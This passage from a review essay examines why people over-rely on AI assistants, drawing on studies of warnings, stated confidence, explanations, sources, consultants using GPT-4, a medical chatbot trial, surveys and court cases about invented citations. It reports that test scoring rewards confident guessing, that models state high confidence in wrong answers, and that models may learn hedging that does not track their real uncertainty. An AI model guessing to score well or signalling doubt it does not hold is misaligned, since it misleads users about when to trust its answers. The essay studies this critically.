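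The confidence rating doesn't settle this either. On the interpretation used here, people who give the rating are judging their own metacompetence, and they can be wrong about it. Carter's overconfident Mr. X would have given himself the highest rating. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how certain people felt, not whether their decisions to rely on AI were appropriate.

Participants' written comments suggest what was missing. Many said they would be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some drew conclusions the researchers hadn't intended. For example, one person took an example about privacy to mean that AI could look up real medical records. Others doubted the examples. One wrote that the AI on the cards "gives substantially worse responses than any I have used", and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month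 for ChatGPT. So a description of failures needs to match what people see when they use the system, or they may dismiss it.

### Does a change in trust imply a change in reliance?

Trust and reliance can be closely related. Srinivasan and Thomason had 60 laypeople answer science questions and 20 doctors make diagnoses, each working through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After every problem, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers then looked at the next problem on which the participant and the AI disagreed.

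People switched to the AI's answer much more often when their trust was high. Across the two tasks and two versions of the AI, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Trust was also correlated with overreliance (0.50 to 0.78) and negatively correlated with underreliance (−0.90 to −0.74). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

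The correlations look stronger than the link between trust and any single decision. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust level and correlated the levels with the average behaviour at each, which removes most of the variation between decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust of 0 to 60% at a trust of 10, and every level is equally common. The averages would then have a correlation of 1 with trust, but the correlation across single decisions would be only about 0.19.

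The researchers also observed the doctors' trust but did not manipulate it. A doctor who finds a run of cases difficult may both trust the AI more and switch more often because she is less sure of herself. Some of the 20 doctors may also have been more inclined than others both to trust and to defer. So the study doesn't prove that lowering a doctor's trust would make her switch less.

Even if lowering trust did have that effect, it wouldn't necessarily improve her decisions. The doctors' results suggest it would reduce one error and increase the other.

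The questions about trust also differed between studies. Srinivasan and Thomason asked about one AI on one task, just after participants had seen whether it was right and just before they used it again, whereas Spearing and colleagues asked about AI-generated information in general. Trust in a particular system on a particular task seems more likely than general trust to guide reliance on that system, which fits Lee and See's idea of functional specificity. Nobody has tested this explanation by lowering each kind of trust separately.

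Srinivasan and Thomason's main aim was to use trust ratings to decide when to intervene. In one experiment, whenever a person's trust rose above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its current answer might be wrong. These reasons reduced overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23% and improved final accuracy by 8 to 20%, depending on the task and the version of the AI. Giving such reasons with every answer helped less. In another experiment, people had to wait ten seconds before deciding, but only when their trust was high. This also reduced overreliance.

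These results are more promising than those for a standing notice, because a reason to doubt a particular answer gives the user something to think about, and she doesn't see one with every answer. However, the method relied on people rating their trust after every question. Attempts to infer trust from behaviour instead weren't accurate enough to predict when it was too high or too low.

### General warnings and targeted cues

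Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice false answers from AI while using it for a task. They distinguish three steps that many studies treat as one: being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Each can happen without the others. Ruth could read the notice, suspect that the answer about the blood thinner is wrong, find the pharmacy closed when she tries to check, and follow the answer anyway.

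All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two scepticism. So when a warning has no effect on reliance, it is often impossible to tell whether people ignored it or took it seriously but had no good way to check.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to use but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Calling the effects mixed is fair, because one disclaimer did help with logic questions. They consider cues about where an AI system tends to fail more promising, though they say the evidence is limited.

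The evidence may be even more limited than they suggest. They credit Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions with improving appropriate reliance in three domains, but the descriptions brought no significant overall gain over the AI's answers alone. The table classes only two other studies as using cues about the type of content, and neither cue described where an AI fails. One study trained consultants to write prompts, and the other tested whether GPT-4 was more persuasive in political debates when it had personal information about its opponent.

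The review also found no study that varied the category of content to see whether people scrutinise some kinds of answer more than others. Each experiment typically kept to one category, such as medicine. If participants check a lot of medical answers, they may be responding to the risks of medical advice, or they may check answers on any topic just as much. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same people answers from a riskier and a safer category and record which ones they check.

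## Experiments with confidence statements, explanations and sources

ChatGPT's standing notice is the same for every answer, so it can't help Ruth decide which answers to take to the pharmacist. An assistant could instead attach a level of confidence, an explanation or a source to each answer. This would come closer to the signalling that Karen Jones expects of richly trustworthy people. But it works only if the assistant can tell its good answers from its bad ones and users then treat them differently.

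### Calibration and discrimination

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from discrimination. A model's confidence discriminates if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
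| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence never changes, so it doesn't help a user choose between answers. A user who accepts only the answers B gives with 90% confidence and rejects the rest makes 80 good decisions, compared with 60 if she accepts every answer.

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for A, which is no better than chance, and 0.81 for B.

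According to Yona and colleagues, published AUCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. At these values, the confidence levels of right and wrong answers still overlap a lot. B's user had to reject 15 right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. With an AUC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%.

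### What models state about their confidence

Users never see some of the better signals of whether an answer is right. A language model produces text in small pieces, or tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's internal confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares this with the confidence that GPT-4 and several other older models stated when asked. Their stated confidence was above 80 out of 100 whether the answer was right or wrong. Their token probabilities were more informative, since probabilities above 80% were more common for right answers than for wrong ones.

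*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports a similar result from a test of four systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Each system expressed high confidence in 88% to 94% of its wrong answers. The figures for all four systems add up to 224 wrong answers out of 948. The systems expressed lower confidence in only 28 answers, of which 18 were wrong. So a lower rating was a useful warning, but only 8% of the wrong answers had one.

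In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University compared chatbots with people in five studies. Both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified quick sketches, and answered two sets of trivia questions. In the last three studies, they also estimated their total scores before and after the task. The table gives average results for the first set of trivia questions, which had two options each and were hard to look up.

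| Who answered | Right (of 22) | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

After answering, Haiku estimated its score closely, but its confidence in individual answers did not indicate which were right. Gemini greatly overestimated its score but was somewhat better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who knew only how accurately each chatbot estimated its score would probably trust the wrong one's confidence in a particular answer.

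In the most striking failure, Gemini identified an average of 0.93 out of 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. The full results are more mixed than the university press release *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, in which Bittel reports that only the human participants seemed able to adjust their expectations after a task. Haiku's estimates improved after both sets of trivia questions, while people's estimates didn't improve significantly after the first. Across all five studies, the chatbots estimated their total scores more accurately than people in 13 of 24 comparisons and less accurately in seven. Each chatbot answered the same questions up to 100 times, which measures its behaviour on those questions precisely but reveals less about how it would do on others.

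Cash suggests in the press release that when a question is important, users ask a chatbot how confident it is and treat low confidence as a sign not to trust the answer. The nursing results support this, but they also show why high confidence isn't a sign to trust it. Ruth therefore learns very little if her assistant expresses no doubt about the blood thinner.

### Tests that reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest why models guess. They argue that hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and persist because of how developers test models afterwards.

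The argument about pretraining rests on a comparison between two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. A model that produces only valid statements could also be used to recognise them, by checking which statements it considers likely. If a model is bad at recognising them, it must therefore make errors when it produces them. For a pretrained model,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

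The misclassification rate is how often the model would be wrong about whether a statement is valid, when half of the statements are valid and half are errors. V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. When both terms are small, a model that misclassified 10% of statements would make errors in about 20% of the statements it produced.

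Models often misclassify facts that follow no pattern. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear many times.

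Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for that. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is better than none. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing helps only when confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

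They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first by right answers. With a point added for each right answer and subtracted for each error, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. GPT-5-mini had fewer right answers because it declined questions. When the instructions told both models always to make their best guess, it got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%.

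In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models released in 2025. They also tried a check in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
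| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but a developer who counted only right answers would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question. Sosa holds that the risk a hunter should accept depends on the state of the hunt, and a stated penalty gives the model similar information. This comparison is an interpretation, but the test distinguishes knowing the answers from knowing when to answer.

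### Incentives or ability?

Better incentives might not be enough. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that they would lose 1 point for an error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models were so overconfident, despite being told the penalty, that they scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. This doesn't refute the explanation based on incentives, since a sentence in a prompt can't undo months of training that rewarded guessing.

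Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, and less by getting better at recognising which questions they will get wrong, which they may never do perfectly. They propose a more modest goal, "faithful uncertainty", in which a model expresses more doubt the more likely it is to give a different answer when asked again.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example of an error that faithful uncertainty would catch. When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, a popular chatbot confidently gave three different wrong answers. The disagreement between them was a sign of uncertainty, which the chatbot could in principle have reported. Faithful uncertainty wouldn't catch an error that a model repeats every time, though for Ruth such an error about the blood thinner is as dangerous as a guess.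 Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can fix them.

They also argue that models still need self-knowledge when they can search the web. A model that can't tell what it knows may search unnecessarily, fail to search when it needs to, or accept a bad source over its own correct answer.

Developers' published guidelines set different standards for expressing uncertainty. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which is close to faithful uncertainty. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as summarised by Kalai and colleagues, ranks outcomes as "correct answer > no answer > wrong answer". A confident mistake could meet Anthropic's standard if the model was in fact confident, but it is the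 worst outcome in OpenAI's ranking. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call that ranking vague. It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it can't determine how sure a model should be before it answers a question about medicines.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

Users may not benefit from a model's internal confidence, even when it is useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 Americans estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Some saw multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw short trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o.

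People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so some of the information it contained about reliability didn't reach readers.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have given models their assured style, because people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations.

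The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were closer to the truth there, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The same problem made Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions less useful.

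This experiment only simulated honest wording, since no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Participants saw every level of doubt attached to every kind of answer, so they had little reason to learn to rely on the wording. The effect might be larger with an assistant known for its candour.

An experiment led by Sunnie Kim and published in 2024 tested how an AI's phrasing of doubt affects people's reliance on it. In it, 404 people answered medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. First-person phrasing, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal phrasing, such as "It's not clear, but", had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

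### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of adding an explanation or links to sources to an answer. In the main experiment, 308 American adults answered hard two-choice questions with help from a fictional model, "Theta", which was wrong half the time. Each participant saw every combination in the table.

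| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

When answers came with no explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. The experiment used questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible.

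Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and seemed to discourage further questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, people said they would ask a follow-up question 71% of the time without an explanation and 28% with one. Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Even so, people with sources got 53% right, hardly better than the 50% they would have got by copying Theta every time.

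Sources are of limited use if people don't read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, so this doesn't prove that reading the sources helped. In these cases, people who opened a source still answered incorrectly most of the time, although the links were real and mostly accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages might do harm.

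Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. With only three contradictory explanations, some of this difference may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. That seems worth trying, since most people accepted the answers despite seeing the contradictory explanations.

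### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided explanations make wrong answers persuasive, including arguments against the answer might help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved each of eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, knowing they would earn 25 cents for each correct judgement. The AI had solved four of the problems correctly.

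The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the AI's answers. The other four also saw, respectively, its reasoning trace (the text a model generates before its final answer), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. The last two columns of the table give discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from the published rates.

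| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the other explanations mainly persuaded them. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the full reasoning trace distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as those who saw the two-sided explanation, but were more willing to accept answers in general. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47%) in the group that saw no explanation.

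The two-sided explanation may still be the best choice when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, because people accepted the fewest wrong answers with it. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54% and 47% could easily be due to chance.

People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the argument for the answer as helpful most often, in 83% of cases. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't find it helpful. An explanation that satisfies Ruth may therefore make her less likely to notice a mistake.

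### Can an admission of doubt mislead?

People who admit when they are uncertain tend to be believed more when they are not. An assistant that is good at expressing doubt might gain the same trust without deserving it.

There is little evidence that expressing doubt about an answer makes people trust that answer more. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, "I am not sure" lowered confidence, and in the 2024 study, first-person doubt reduced agreement. However, longer explanations raised confidence, so a long, articulate explanation of why an answer is uncertain might partly undo the warning.

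The greater danger is with answers that express no doubt. None of these experiments tested the objection directly by letting people get used to an assistant's admissions of doubt and then giving them a confident wrong answer. Two results suggest that it deserves such a test. Cabrera and colleagues' participants seemed to rely on the AI more for ordinary items once they knew where it was weak. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9 with neither sources nor an explanation), though few people opened the sources. An admission of doubt, as a sign of honesty, may likewise reassure people who never check how reliable it is.

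It is reasonable to trust an assistant's confident answers more if the answers it doubts are more likely to be wrong. In the example of assistants A and B, 40% of B's answers were wrong overall, but only 10% of those it marked 90% confident were. In the nursing exam, 24% of all answers and 22% of high-confidence answers were wrong, so high confidence was a poor reason to skip checking an answer.

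Yona and colleagues warn that training could make this harder to notice, because a model may learn to sound unsure without its hedging reflecting its actual uncertainty. It might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare. Ruth's assistant would then sound suitably cautious about unusual medicines but give her no warning when it was wrong about two common ones.

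## Field studies, surveys and court records

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far answered questions a researcher had chosen, and few had much to lose by getting one wrong. Outside the laboratory, people use AI for their own work, health and legal disputes. They might be more careful when a mistake could harm them, or less careful because they are busy. Two large experiments come closer to these conditions. Surveys add what people report about themselves, and court records document some of what has gone wrong.

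### Consultants with a case to solve

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The study used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, so the results are dated, although the journal article only appeared in March 2026. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because taking part counted towards their bonuses and the firm told managers which consultants had finished in the top 20%.

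About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with access to GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictitious company on which of its three brands to invest in. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. As Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains, the AI handled the numbers in the spreadsheet correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews with company insiders. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had both GPT-4 and training in how to use it.

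| Group | Consultants | Chose the right brand | Average time | Quality of argument (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Most consultants could solve the case without help, so they had the competence it required. On the interpretation used here, some of them lacked the ability to see that they should use their own judgement on it.

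The last column helps explain why. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated how clear and persuasive each recommendation was, and gave higher marks to consultants who had used GPT-4, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged the work by its style would have been misled too.

### Training that included a warning

The journal article describes the training as videos and documents about using GPT-4 effectively. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, adds that the training lasted about 30 minutes and included a warning. Consultants who were about to solve the business case saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying heavily on it for such tasks. So the training was more than the lesson in writing prompts that Blanchard and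 colleagues list in their review, because it also included a warning specific to the kind of work the consultants were about to do.

The trained consultants chose the right brand 10.6 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. That difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.082), and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 1, so the training may have done no harm but is unlikely to have helped much.

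Candelon and colleagues wonder whether training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. It may instead have led them to use GPT-4 more for everything. Among consultants with GPT-4, the trained ones spent nearly five minutes less on the case than the untrained ones, and training slightly raised the quality of work on the shoe. More reliance would produce both results, since it helps where the AI is good and harms where it is bad. But no group got the warning without the lessons in effective use, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

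BCG also states that even participants who had been warned "did not challenge its output". That is too strong, because 60% of the trained consultants reached the right answer. If GPT-4's first answer was always wrong, at most 40% of them can have accepted it, and some of those might have failed anyway, as 15.5% of the consultants without AI did.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task outside GPT-4's range. They add that a new model may bring any given task within range, so the 2023 warning may be out of date.

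### People with symptoms to explain

The consultants were experts at the kind of task they were given, but people who ask a chatbot about a medical problem usually are not. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Participants read scenarios describing everyday medical problems as if the problems were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

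The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table compares how the models did alone with how often a relevant condition came up when people talked to them.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right level of care | With people: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
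| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People did much worse than the models they were using. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. People with a model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

Some of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. In seven of these, the person supplied more symptoms later. If Ruth asks about a new tablet and forgets to mention her blood thinner, even an excellent assistant can't warn her about the combination. If she then accepts its answer, she will count as overreliant, although her mistake was leaving out the blood thinner.

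The rest of the loss happened when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. So participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

People with a model would have scored better if they had listed every condition it mentioned. An answer counted as right if it included one correct condition, and wrong ones carried no penalty, so this approach would have succeeded about 69% of the time. The scoring rule may also exaggerate the gap between the models and the people, because a longer list has more chances of a match. It can't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one.

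In the transcripts, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have used the type of question to predict which advice they would get, and a case like this would make any failure domain hard to learn. One participant did use a method like the one Magnus described, apparently holding back a piece of information to test whether the model's suggestions fitted it.

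Tests without human participants predicted these failures poorly. In several cases, the models answered more than 80% of the relevant medical exam questions correctly, but people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

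The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or panic. Newer models also have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. Repeating the experiment with current models could settle this, but it would again need real people.

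### What users report about themselves

Researchers chose the tasks in both experiments, so neither shows what people do when they choose what to ask. Surveys can cover this everyday use, but they rely on what people remember and how they describe it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey about ChatGPT that 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, answered in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across false answers, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure.

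About half of the users (49%) said that false answers hadn't changed their trust, while 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Most users said they checked what they were told, 38% always and 51% sometimes, while 11% said they never did.

Many users said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be right. This makes better sense as a policy about risk, like that of Sosa's hunter, than as a description of the system, because ChatGPT doesn't become less accurate when more depends on the answer. But a user can know which mistakes would be serious without knowing which answers are likely to be wrong. If she checks only the important answers, she will catch some errors that matter, but she may spend a lot of time checking answers that the system almost always gets right.

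Another user came closer to metacompetence. This person was more likely to check an answer when an error would have serious effects, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew too little to judge it themselves. The last reason concerns the user's own ability, and the overconfident Ruth misjudges hers.

Some users relied on a feeling that an answer was odd. Ryser and colleagues recommend using this intuition, especially when checking isn't feasible, but acknowledge that it can mislead. Henderson and Horgan's biologist shows that intuition can be a real skill, but she acquired hers through training. A chatbot user who never finds out which answers were wrong may only learn to notice answers that seem odd.

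### What self-report can't show

That problem also affects the survey's figures. Among the people who had encountered false answers, 58% said they recognised them by their poor quality. People may never notice a false answer that looks good. The 68% is therefore the share who have noticed an error, and the share who have received one is probably higher. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

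People's accounts of checking are also doubtful. Some participants claimed to check everything but elsewhere admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. The survey itself changed some people's attitudes because it included an example of a false answer. One person wrote that this example had made them unsure about every answer an AI had ever given them, but nobody followed up to see whether they behaved differently afterwards.

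Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues mention, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey, 11% said they never check and 51% said they check only sometimes. Together, these groups make up the 62% who accept at least some answers unchecked, so the two surveys may describe much the same behaviour despite the gap between 66% and 11%.

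Blanchard and colleagues summarise a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which people who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability at the task reported more. This could be because people stop checking when they trust the system, but it fits equally well with the idea that people who don't check find few mistakes and so become more confident in the system. Reporting more critical thinking also doesn't show that people made better decisions, because a person can think hard and still reject a right answer.

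Records of people's behaviour avoid some of these problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 study that logged 77 people using a language model for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the model's answers. People who relied on the model too much often skipped reading the task and copied whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over the false information but then accepted it, and a questionnaire might have recorded them as sceptical users.

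Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. In another experiment in the review, people used either a language model or an ordinary search engine to choose a car. They reported being more satisfied with the language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### Lawyers, an airline and a database

Court records show how some people used AI assistants when the consequences were real. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the court sanctioned New York lawyers who had submitted a brief citing six cases invented by a language model. In 2024, a judge in a British Columbia child custody dispute ordered a lawyer who had submitted citations invented by ChatGPT to pay costs and review all of her files.

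Invented citations are a very clear failure domain. A lawyer can recognise a citation at a glance and needs no special skill to check in a legal database whether the case exists. She also risks her reputation if the citation is false. The lawyers' failure to check suggests that they either didn't know about the problem or knew and didn't act on it. The records collected in the review don't establish which. The cases would show that knowing about a failure domain isn't enough only if the lawyers knew about this one.

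In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible. Unlike the lawyers, who had a professional duty to check, the customer didn't have to bear the cost of relying on the chatbot. A customer who trusts a company's official channel may be using quite good judgement about sources and still get a wrong answer.

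Blanchard and colleagues take the ruling as a sign that disclosure gives companies only limited protection. The ruling supports this only indirectly, because correct information on another page is different from a warning beside the chatbot that its answers may be wrong.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of legal cases involving material invented by AI. On 14 May 2026 it contained 1,434 cases from around the world, enough to show that *Mata v. Avianca* wasn't an isolated case and that three years of publicity hadn't ended the problem.

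The count can't give a rate because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The 1,434 would be about one in 700 if there were a million such documents, and about one in 7,000 if there were ten million. Both figures would be too low by an unknown amount, since the database can only include fabrications that somebody noticed and reported.

For the same reason, a growing count doesn't show that warnings fail. Suppose lawyers prepare 100,000 documents with AI in one year and 2% contain an invented case, which makes 2,000 bad documents. If a warning then halves the rate to 1%, but the number of documents prepared with AI triples to 300,000, there will be 3,000 bad documents even though the warning worked. To measure the warning's effect, someone would have to compare similar lawyers who did and didn't receive it, and check all their documents instead of waiting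 for a judge to find the mistakes.

Ibrahim and colleagues made a broader count using 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm involving AI. Three language models labeled whether each report involved people relying on a system without adequate checking, and a report counted only if all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, and they remained a substantial share of all reported incidents. Because the denominator is reported incidents, this share can show how often overreliance features in those incidents, but not how often people rely on AI too much.

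### What companies tell their users

Users could avoid more of these mistakes if AI companies told them where their systems fail. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote that developers give no guidance on how best to use language models, and that people learn mostly by trial and error and from online forums. "No guidance" is an overstatement, since ChatGPT has its standing notice, though it is very general.

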